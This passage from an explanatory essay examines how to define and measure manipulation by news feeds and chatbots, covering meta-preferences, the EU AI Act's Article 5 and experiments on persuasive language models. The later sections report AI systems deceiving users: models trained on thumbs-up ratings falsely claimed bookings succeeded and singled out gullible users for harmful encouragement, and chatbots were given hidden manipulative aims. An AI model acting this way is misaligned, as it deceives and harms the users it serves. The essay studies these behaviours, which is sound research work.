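To use a baseline, the company has to decide which version of Ines counts as uninfluenced by its feed. It could avoid that decision if Ines could say which changes are acceptable, or if some ways of changing a person were wrong regardless of the result.

### Preferences about preferences

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that causal analysis alone can't distinguish a welcome change from an unwelcome one, because a recommender may cause a change its user is happy about. They like the idea of penalising some preference shifts, as Carroll and colleagues do, but disagree with using random recommendations to define which shifts are natural. In their view, a remedy has to consider the user's meta-preferences, which are preferences about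 her own preferences.

A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as wishing you didn't enjoy a film that you do enjoy. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made the idea famous in 1971 with the example of a drug addict who wants the drug but also wants to stop wanting it. Ashton and Franklin add preferences about change, giving the example that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them because he feels he is missing out. People generally welcome changes to their preferences that come from knowledge or experience they have sought out, but not changes that someone else engineers without their permission.

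Suppose Ines tells the company in January that she would like to follow politics more closely but doesn't want to be frightened into it. One feed then raises her interest in immigration with articles that explain the law, and another raises it by the same amount by showing her crime stories late at night. Any measure that only compares her preferences with a baseline gives both feeds the same score. Her meta-preferences favour the first feed, which seems like the right judgment.

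Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could request a user's permission before showing her something that would change her, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. It could also show her the preferences it has inferred. If her viewing suggests that she likes 1970s musicals but she disagrees, it could treat those choices as an anomaly.

To ask Ines for permission, the company still needs a baseline, because it has to predict how the stories would change her compared with other stories. But Ines would weigh that comparison herself, so the company would no longer have to treat either set of stories as the right one. It would still choose which comparison to show her. She might well refuse if the company compared its recommender with a chronological feed, which would leave her less interested in immigration than the recommender would, and agree if it chose a random feed, which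 would leave her more interested.

Her meta-preferences can also conflict with what she wants now, as when she reads angry stories at midnight and regrets it in the morning. Ashton and Franklin say meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant may change what you want for lunch, but it won't change your wish to be healthy. A chronic illness might change that wish.

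But a meta-preference's stability doesn't show that it should take priority. Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt in 1975 that a desire about desires is still only a desire, and so has no special authority. If Ines's family had taught her that politics is not for women, she might have a very stable wish to be less interested in it. A feed that followed this wish would help keep her out of politics. Ashton and Franklin allow preferences about meta-preferences, and so on without limit, but the same question arises at each level.

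They also admit that a recommender could manipulate the meta-preferences themselves, and leave open how easy this would be. A rule that requires consent can even give the feed a reason to do it. Suppose the feed may show Ines immigration stories every day only if she agrees, and that in January she would refuse. Five days of stories that make indifference to politics look shameful would change her mind, and she clicks those stories with probability 0.4. With the click rates from the original example, the feed's month would then earn

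$$5 \times 0.4 + 5 \times 0.4 + 20 \times 0.8 = 20$$

clicks, compared with 15 for a month of varied stories. The feed therefore gains by changing what she will agree to.

The company could treat Ines's meta-preferences as delicate state and train the feed on a path-specific objective. But it would then need a default for how those meta-preferences would have developed, which is the baseline problem again. Using her January meta-preferences forever would hold her to wishes she may since have dropped for good reasons. Inferring new ones from her behaviour is also risky. *The Problem of Behaviour and Preference Manipulation in AI Systems* (2022) points out that it is hard to tell whether a system that keeps learning has learned something about its users or has taught them to behave in a certain way.

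### Approval after the change

Ines may not be able to judge in January whether she would welcome a change. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change what people value and can't be properly understood beforehand. This is a good reason to ask people afterwards whether they approve of the change. Parents who make a child practise the piano often hope the child will later be glad they did.

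Suppose the company asks Ines in June whether she is glad that the feed got her interested in immigration. She says yes, but six months of stories have convinced her that anyone who ignores the subject is a fool. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein discussed this problem in 2019 for nudges, which are changes to how options are presented. Sunstein and Richard Thaler had proposed that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". But if a nudge changes someone's values, they may approve of it only because it worked. The more thoroughly a feed converts its users, the better it would do on this test. A company that trained its feed to win users' approval afterwards would be rewarding it for converting them.

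Richard Pettigrew gives the later self's values only part of the weight. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposes that someone whose values may change should rate each option by the values of her past, present and future selves, and then take a weighted average of the ratings. He later applied the idea to nudges.

For a simplified version with two selves, suppose that in January Ines would give half a year of immigration news 2 points out of 10 and half a year of varied news 6. In June she would give the immigration news 9 if that was what she had read, or the varied news 7 if she had read that. If her January self has weight $w$, the options score

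$$2w + 9(1-w) \quad\text{and}\quad 6w + 7(1-w),$$

so the immigration news wins if $w$ is less than one third. Someone therefore has to choose $w$, and to decide that a 9 from one version of Ines means as much as a 9 from another. A feed that made its users fanatical would also benefit from their very high scores. The company could ignore the scores of manipulated selves, but it would first have to know which selves those were. It could instead require that every version of Ines approve, which needs no weights but often leaves nothing that the feed is allowed to do.

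Pettigrew's theory is more convincing as advice to someone making her own decision, because she can choose the weights herself. A company that chose the weights for Ines would be deciding how much her present wishes matter.

Other philosophers think the test should be how a person came to have her values, not whether she approves of the result. In an example by Alfred Mele, Ann, a philosopher, has chosen to devote herself to her work. Her dean wants her colleague Beth to be just as productive, so he has brainwashers secretly give Beth the same values. Beth now approves of her life as much as Ann does, but most people would say that only Ann's devotion is her own.

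John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) turns this into a test. Roughly, a desire is autonomous if the person didn't resist its development when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention. Her reflection must also be uninhibited and free of self-deception.

The company could approximate this test by showing Ines a record of what the feed did. She might like her new interest but be appalled to learn that the feed showed her the most alarming stories on evenings when she was anxious. Asking her only about the new interest would miss this objection. Christman's test still depends on a counterfactual, how she would have reacted, but it doesn't require knowing what she would otherwise have preferred. This makes it easier to investigate. The company can show real people such a record, although their reactions in June may differ from those they would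 have had in February.

The condition about reflection is harder to check. If the feed has taught Ines to dismiss any criticism of her favourite sources, she may look at the record and not object. To decide whether the feed inhibited her reflection, the company needs some idea of how well she would have reflected without it, or how well a person ought to reflect. Christman's account also accepts any desire, however submissive, if its history passes the test. He sees this as respecting people's own values. Some feminist philosophers object that a woman who has absorbed oppressive norms may endorse them on reflection.

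### How the change came about

In her 2023 essay series *The Value Change Problem*, Nora Ammann argues that the legitimacy of a change in values depends on how it happens. On her tentative account, a change is legitimate, roughly, to the extent that the person undergoing it can steer and correct it. One example, from Agnes Callard's work on aspiration, is a student who takes a class in order to come to love classical music. She can't fully judge the result in advance, and her approval afterwards would prove little, but she takes an active part in the change and can leave the class.

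Ines's case is less clear. She can search for football, but her freedom to change course may be of little use to her if the feed has stopped showing it and she no longer thinks to look for it. Deciding how much freedom is enough is a value judgment, and so is the view that people should direct their own development. Some people would rather defer to a religious teacher, and may be glad to have given up some control.

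El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) examine mechanisms of influence in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They call a generative AI system rationally persuasive if it relies on relevant facts, sound reasoning or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulative if it relies on exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or misrepresenting information. They also list mechanisms that can contribute to harm, such as building rapport, acting like a human and personalising messages. Akbulut and colleagues later built experiments on this approach.

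This definition is much easier to apply because a researcher can look for a false claim or an appeal to guilt without knowing what the person would otherwise have believed. It also doesn't count changing someone's mind with a good argument as manipulation. If the feed shows Ines a sound explanation of a new visa law, her views may end up very different from what they would have been with a random feed, but the feed hasn't manipulated her.

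The definition suits a chatbot that writes its own messages better than a feed that selects other people's. Suppose the feed shows Ines fifty accurate reports of crimes by immigrants and none of crimes by anyone else. A reviewer who checked each article would find no false statement, but the selection misrepresents who commits crime. The reviewer can see this only by comparing the selection with a fair one, which is a baseline for content. The word "bias" also implies a standard of good reasoning, because some heuristics, such as trusting a doctor, are usually sensible.

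Protecting reasoning is itself a value judgment, and it permits some influence that people may fear. A company could use sound arguments to move millions of voters toward one party while withholding equally sound arguments for the other. Each conversation might count as rational persuasion, but many people would still object to one company having so much influence over an election.

Another proposal, from an online forum discussion, would define irresistible manipulation as influence that crosses a person's boundary without passing through the channels by which she controls what affects her. It uses Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside, so that, if you know the state of the blanket, the outside tells you nothing more about the inside. Andrew Critch's formalisation measures how far the outside gets past it:

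$$I\left((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1});\, E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t\right).$$

$V$ is the person's interior, $A$ is the part of her boundary through which she acts, $P$ is the part through which she perceives, $E$ is the environment, and $I$ is mutual information. The measure is zero if the environment affects her only through her perceptions.

If the boundary is Ines's senses, an invented crime report scores zero, just like an honest article, because both reach her through her eyes. The modeller would have to draw the boundary inside her mind, so that honest reasons pass through it and manipulative appeals bypass it. That requires already knowing which appeals are manipulative, which is what the definition was meant to establish.

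### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, combines a test of method with a test of outcome. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". It applies only if the techniques have the "objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also cause people to take a decision "that they would not have otherwise taken", in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

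All these conditions must hold at once, and there must also be a plausible causal link from the technique, through the distorted behaviour, to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* counts this link as a further condition and concludes that the threshold is high and partly subjective.

The law therefore keeps a counterfactual baseline, expressed by the word "otherwise". The European Commission's 2025 *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* describe this baseline in at least three ways. One passage compares a person's decision with what she would normally have decided without the manipulative technique. A passage on deception compares her behaviour with how she would have behaved without the AI system or its deceptive content. A passage on persuasion compares people's decisions with what they might have decided "if they were fully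 aware of the influences at play".

These comparisons can give different answers. Suppose the feed shows Ines accurate crime stories on her most anxious evenings for months, and she then sells her flat at a large loss and moves away. Without the feed, she would have stayed. If it had shown her the same stories in the morning, she might still have sold, because the stories themselves frightened her. If she had known how the feed chose them, she might have discounted them and stayed. Whether she made a decision she "would not have otherwise taken" therefore depends on whether an authority imagines removing the feed, its timing or her ignorance of how it worked.

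For systems that affect groups, the European Commission avoids some of this uncertainty by asking whether the technique is likely to impair an "average" individual in the targeted group. It borrows the idea from consumer law, where the average consumer is "reasonably well informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". The test is not statistical, so nobody has to prove that a certain percentage of people changed their behaviour. An authority can therefore apply the law without a simulator of Ines, but it has to judge how careful people ought to be. Where the influence is highly personalised, as in her feed, the authority may examine her case individually, so it may still have to ask what she would have done.

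The law doesn't require anyone to have intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The European Commission reads that word as covering techniques that are designed, or objectively aim, to undermine a person's autonomy. Citing the survey by Carroll and colleagues, it includes techniques that a system learns from its training data or because they earn reward. But manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" doesn't count if the provider has taken appropriate precautions. An authority classifying the feed's evening timing would still have to decide whether it was a learned technique or a side effect, which is similar to the distinction that formal definitions of intent try to draw.

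The requirement of significant harm excludes many cases that philosophers would call manipulation. In the European Commission's guidelines, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking falls outside the ban because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. Susser and colleagues would presumably still call its hidden influence manipulation, as they do in their second martini story. Consent matters in the law too. The guidelines allow a language-learning system to use subliminal techniques if it is open about them and the user freely consents.

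Most people would agree that quitting smoking is good for you, but not that Ines should care more about immigration. The main harms that the Commission lists are physical, psychological, financial and economic, so a change in her political interests would not be enough by itself, though the loss on her flat or lasting anxiety could be. The guidelines also treat personalised recommendations as persuasion if they are based on transparent algorithms and the user's preferences and controls. A company that explained its ranking and let Ines adjust it would therefore have a reasonable defence.

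Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, criticised an earlier draft of the Act for protecting behaviour but not preferences. They noted that a system might distort someone's preferences now and so change her behaviour harmfully much later, when nobody would connect the two. The final text still refers to behaviour and decisions, but the Commission's guidelines partly address this criticism by including effects on how people form opinions and beliefs. For subliminal techniques, the guidelines also mention the formation of values and opinions, a criterion that the Future of Privacy Forum considers highly subjective and possibly difficult to apply.

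Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, doubts that the Act will prevent another kind of slow harm, in which a chatbot could reinforce a user's low mood over months of conversations that each seem insignificant. He accepts that the Act covers harm that accumulates. He also argues that telling users they are talking to a machine doesn't solve the problem, since people can become attached to a chatbot while knowing what it is, and some evidence suggests that such labels increase trust. The guidelines do list cumulative effects among the factors that make harm significant, and give the example of a companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent. But an authority would still have to trace the harm to a prohibited technique, which is difficult if no single conversation contains an obvious one.

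No published decision under Article 5(1)(a) appears to exist yet. The prohibitions have applied since February 2025, but authorities gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Chatbots Must Now Confess They're AI and Deepfakes Need Labels*. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

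National authorities do much of the enforcement, but Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 member states. The Commission's AI Office now has an online complaint form for systems under its authority. Complainants must identify themselves and describe the incident, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Ines could describe what the feed showed her, but she would have little evidence of why it selected those stories. Some rules on fines are also unfinished. Under a draft described in Rijo's *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (2026), certain investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for fines, up to a maximum of ten years.

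The guidelines are not binding. *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) notes that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the prohibitions authoritatively. The court could therefore adopt any of the three readings of "otherwise", or a different one.

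## What do these definitions show about language models?

Suppose Ines closes the news feed and asks a chatbot whether her country should admit more foreign nurses. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained to produce text, so it writes its own arguments instead of choosing other people's. Researchers need new measurements to apply the definitions to it. For the baseline, they use a control group of people who read something else or talk to a different chatbot. They measure the preference shift as a change in what Ines says she believes or what she does with a few dollars. Whether the chatbot has an incentive to change her depends on which answers earned it reward in training. Intent is the hardest to measure, and researchers infer it from the chatbot's behaviour or the reasoning it writes down.

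In 2023, Carroll and colleagues found no study that applied influence diagrams or natural preference shifts to language models. Ward and colleagues have since tried their diagram-based test of intent on GPT-4, but the larger experiments on chatbots address the questions behind the definitions without using the formulas.

### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the incentive. They rewarded Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that behaved almost entirely well beforehand, for thumbs-up ratings from users played by other language models. Each round of training made highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and the updated model then had new conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

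The experiment had four settings, which differed in how the model could get better ratings. In one, the chatbot tries to book a ticket and gets an error message that the user can't see. Users gave bad ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to raise doubts about the trip. A causal influence diagram of this setting has a path from the answer, through the user's false belief, to the rating. In another setting, an undecided user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and later gives better ratings if she tries and enjoys it. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this feedback rule is unrealistic.

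In the other two settings, the user already wants to do something harmful or already holds a political view, and the conversation ends after one answer. The model can get a high rating by agreeing with her, without changing what she wants. A causal diagram with a node for her mood would still have a path from the model's answer through her mood to her rating. Training on approval produced harm in all four settings, but only the first two are clear cases of a system that gains by changing its user.

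Williams and colleagues then changed one of these settings, a therapy chatbot, so that most users preferred sound advice. Only a small share rated harmful encouragement highly, and their descriptions included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2 per cent of all users, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while advising everyone else properly.

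Suppose that 98 of 100 users give a thumbs-up for sound advice and two give one for encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice earns 98 points, giving everyone encouragement earns 2, and giving each user what she likes earns 100. Once the model can tell the users apart, it can gain the last two points by harming those two users, without losing any from the other 98. The result held even when the descriptions left out the hints about gullibility.

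Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither was reliable. They mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language, so a company that relied on those tests could wrongly conclude that the remedy had worked. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of them, which is harder to detect.

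When asked to write out their reasoning, the trained models also almost always described the harmful answer as good for the user, and sometimes openly argued for manipulating her for her own benefit. If this reasoning produced the answers, it is evidence of intent as Ward and colleagues define it. But earlier research found that such reasoning can misrepresent how a model reaches its answer, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion. The behavioural test of intent might give better evidence. For example, an experimenter could tell the model that the user has already submitted her rating and see whether it still encourages her.

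The experiment shows that a model can learn through ordinary training to find and exploit a small group of users. It doesn't measure how many real people would rate harmful answers highly, and it reveals little about long-term change. Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps of conversation, but the training was too unstable to produce more harm than training over one or two steps.

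A similar problem soon appeared in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this reward had weakened the signal that limited flattery. The update changed several other things too, so the incident doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

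### A large experiment with people

Akbulut and colleagues studied real people, but they gave the model its aim in written instructions instead of letting one emerge from training. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, investment and health in each country. Depending on the topic, participants first used a scale from 0 to 100 to indicate their support for a policy, their split of an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, or their preference between two invented food supplements.

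About a third of the participants then discussed the subject with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to move them in one direction using particular manipulative tactics. Another third talked to the same model, which this time had a secret goal but no instructions about tactics, and was told not to deceive them. The control group turned over cards with short arguments that also favoured one side.

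All participants then gave their opinions again. Akbulut and colleagues counted a view as strengthened if someone who began neutral, or on the promoted side, moved at least halfway to the promoted end of the scale. They counted it as flipped if someone who began on the other side crossed the midpoint. The table gives the percentage of eligible participants in each group, calculated from the counts in the paper.

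| Outcome | Slanted cards | Model with a secret goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Policy: flipped | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Investment: strengthened | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| Investment: flipped | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Health: strengthened | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| Health: flipped | 46 | 41 | 55 |

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that, relative to the cards, the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. But the model told to manipulate strengthened more people's views in health (59 per cent) than in finance (49 per cent). Its advantage over the cards was smaller in health because the health cards, presented as reviews from a focus group, were far more persuasive than the investment cards, presented as analysts' opinions. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the difference. Since no group read balanced material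 or nothing at all, the experiments can't show how much either the model or the cards affected people's views.

In the policy experiments, participants could also act on their opinions by giving up part of a small bonus to support a campaign group that the researchers had invented. About 15 per cent of those who talked to the model did so, compared with 12 per cent of those who read the cards, a difference that could be due to chance. The model had a clearer effect on investment. Of the two groups that talked to it, 60 and 62 per cent staked bonus money on their chosen funds, compared with 52 per cent of the control group.

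How the three countries compared also depended on whether stated beliefs or actions were measured. Participants in India strengthened their views less often on policy and health, but were more likely to commit to an action. A company that measured only beliefs would therefore have underestimated at least one kind of influence the model had there.

### Whether the tactics did the work

Akbulut and colleagues measured the manipulative process as well as its results. They had another language model search every reply in the policy experiments for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, and "othering", which means setting a blameless in-group against a bad out-group. The model told to manipulate used at least one tactic in 30.3 per cent of its replies, compared with 8.8 per cent for the model given only a secret goal.

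Manipulative replies were more than three times as common in one group as in the other, yet the two groups changed their minds at nearly the same rate. On policy, 49 per cent of the first group and 46 per cent of the second changed their minds, a difference that is not statistically significant. Most of the model's influence apparently didn't depend on manipulative tactics.

Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in the direction the model was pushing, while othering and casting doubt on people's sources of information were associated with more. These correlations are weak evidence of cause, because a model may turn to guilt when someone is already resisting. The language model that detected these tactics was also less reliable in difficult cases, with an accuracy of 57 per cent on a set chosen to be hard, compared with 95 per cent on clear examples.

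The study tests the mechanism-based definition, which concerns the method of influence, and uses a control group to measure outcomes separately. It doesn't test the definitions based on incentives or intent, because the instructions gave the model its goal. It also doesn't show how many of the people who changed their minds were manipulated, because the outcome measure counts someone convinced by a sound argument the same as someone frightened into agreement. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call this measure "persuasive efficacy".

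*The Hidden Puppet Master* reports a similar gap between tactics and effects in everyday advice. In its experiment, 1,035 people in the US and the UK asked GPT-4o practical questions, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden harmful aim, such as promoting risky investments or making the user dependent on it. In others its hidden aim was meant to benefit the user, and for a control group it had no hidden aim. People who talked to a model with a harmful aim had about twice the odds of moving toward the belief that aim favoured.

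The researchers then applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion to all the conversations. Only one of the nine resulting scores, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated with how much people's beliefs changed, and the correlation was just 0.14. A weak correlation is partly to be expected, because the researchers counted changes in either direction and included the honest conversations, in which good advice can change someone's mind without any manipulative tactic.

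The researchers also asked four language models to read each conversation and predict the participant's final belief. The predictions were moderately correlated with the real changes (0.38 to 0.46), but even the best model was wrong by 14.3 points on average. The average size of a change was 15.7 points, so predicting no change for anyone would have been more accurate than two of the four models. These models are far from reliable enough to serve as the simulator a company would need to estimate a user's natural preference shift.

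### Scoring tactics without people

Benchmarks avoid the cost of recruiting participants by simulating them. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 invented scenarios, such as a user asking for advice about a purchase or a career. GPT-4o played a user with a preset personality and weaknesses for four turns, while the tested model had a private objective. GPT-4o then read the tested model's private reasoning as well as its replies, and scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 tactics.

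Four models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2, averaged more than 30 points out of 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower, although it ranked above three of them on a general leaderboard, so more capable models don't always use more manipulative tactics. Comparisons like this are useful for deciding which models to investigate.

The scores for tactics are not evidence of changes in people. Yue and colleagues also scored how well the simulated user kept her independent judgment, and this score had a correlation of $-0.89$ with the total score for tactics. The experiments with real participants found no correlation nearly as strong. One reason for the difference is that Yue and colleagues averaged their results into 65 points, one for each model and type of scenario, which hides the differences between individual conversations. Another is that the AI judge gave both scores, and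 a version of the same model played the user. If GPT-4o misrepresents how people respond to emotional blackmail, the error will affect both the simulated user's behaviour and the judge's assessment of it.

Models may also behave differently with simulated users. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, the model told to manipulate used a manipulative tactic in 64.5 per cent of its replies, up from 30.3 per cent.

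### Telling people about the hidden aim

If manipulation is hidden influence, revealing it should weaken it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, which shares several researchers with the earlier advice experiment, tests this with 488 people in the US. All of them sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. After its third reply, about half saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw labels identifying the tactics in its replies, and could open an explanation of each tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

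People moved an average of 15.3 points toward the belief the chatbot was promoting when they saw no labels, compared with 3.3 points when they saw the labels. The baseline is a person who faces the same chatbot but knows what it is doing, which resembles one of the baselines in the European Commission's guidelines. The result is good evidence that the chatbot's influence depended on people not knowing what it was doing.

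This result is usually summarised as a 78 per cent reduction, but that figure is less certain than the 12-point difference between the groups. Participants chose their topic from the statements they had rated lowest in belief and confidence. Unusually low ratings tend to rise when people rate something again, even if nothing happens in between. If this accounts for 3 points of the rise in each group, the chatbot moved people by 12.3 points without the labels and 0.3 with them, a reduction of 98 per cent.

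The warning may also have made people distrust everything the chatbot said. No group saw the same warning on an honest chatbot, so the experiment can't distinguish resistance to manipulation from general suspicion. People who saw the labels also rated the chatbot as less capable, though its ratings for ethics and reliability fell further.

A company would also struggle to produce the labels outside the laboratory. In the experiment, they came from the chatbot, which planned its tactic before writing each reply. The researchers had first tried to detect tactics from the text alone. When two of them labelled the same 100 replies, they agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels hardly agreed with either of theirs.

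### A baseline for good influence

With these control groups, researchers can measure how much people changed, but not whether they should have. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) instead uses a baseline meant to represent good influence, taken from four past Deliberative Polls. In these polls, organisers survey members of the public, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, and then survey them again. The tested language models substantially influenced people's views, and tended to shift them in the same direction as the net shifts in the polls.

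A baseline drawn from public deliberation is closer to the ideal of an informed user than a random feed is. A chatbot that changed Ines's mind about foreign nurses would do well against this baseline if people who had discussed the question carefully had changed their minds in the same way. The baseline rests openly on the value judgment that public deliberation is a good way to form opinions, and people can debate that judgment directly.

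Agreement with the polls doesn't rule out manipulation. A model could shift people's views three times as far as deliberation did on every question, and its shifts would still correlate perfectly with those from deliberation. It could also lead people to the same conclusions by frightening them. Net shifts also don't show which individuals changed their minds, so a model might match the polls by persuading people who had good reasons to disagree.

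### Changes that short experiments miss

Most of these experiments measured beliefs immediately after a single conversation. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in 2024 that conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months, but *The Hidden Puppet Master* didn't test whether the changes it measured lasted even a few hours.

Slow drift is even harder to detect. Suppose a chatbot moved its users by a tenth of a point in each conversation. Belief changes in the advice experiment had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so by the usual standards, researchers would need roughly 760,000 people in each group to detect this shift. If the effect accumulated, someone who talked to the chatbot every day would move by about 36 points in a year. Experiments with one conversation per person can't show whether it accumulates. The 2025 study that followed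 people over 20 daily sessions has a better design for this kind of research.

An average can also hide a large effect on a few people, which is the pattern Williams and colleagues found when they trained a model on users' approval. If a chatbot moved 2 per cent of its users by 30 points and had no effect on the rest, the average change would be 0.6 points. The estimated difference between the two groups in the disclosure experiment had a standard error of more than 2 points, so an experiment of that size would almost certainly miss the effect.

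Like the experiment that paid people to leave Facebook, these experiments can't show effects on a whole population. If millions of people used the same chatbot, and it favoured one side, they would also influence each other, and some might hear the same argument from so many people that it seemed like common sense. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments only partly address influence on groups and societies.

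These studies also don't show whether people would endorse the changes. The disclosure experiment came closest, because the researchers revealed the hidden aim at the end and asked everyone to rate the advice again. Ratings fell in both groups, and on three of the five questions they fell more sharply among people who hadn't seen the labels. But participants were judging the advice, minutes after receiving it. Ines might resent a chatbot's hidden reason for recommending a savings plan and still be glad a year later that she had started one. Researchers would have to ask her again then, about both the advice and the change in herself.
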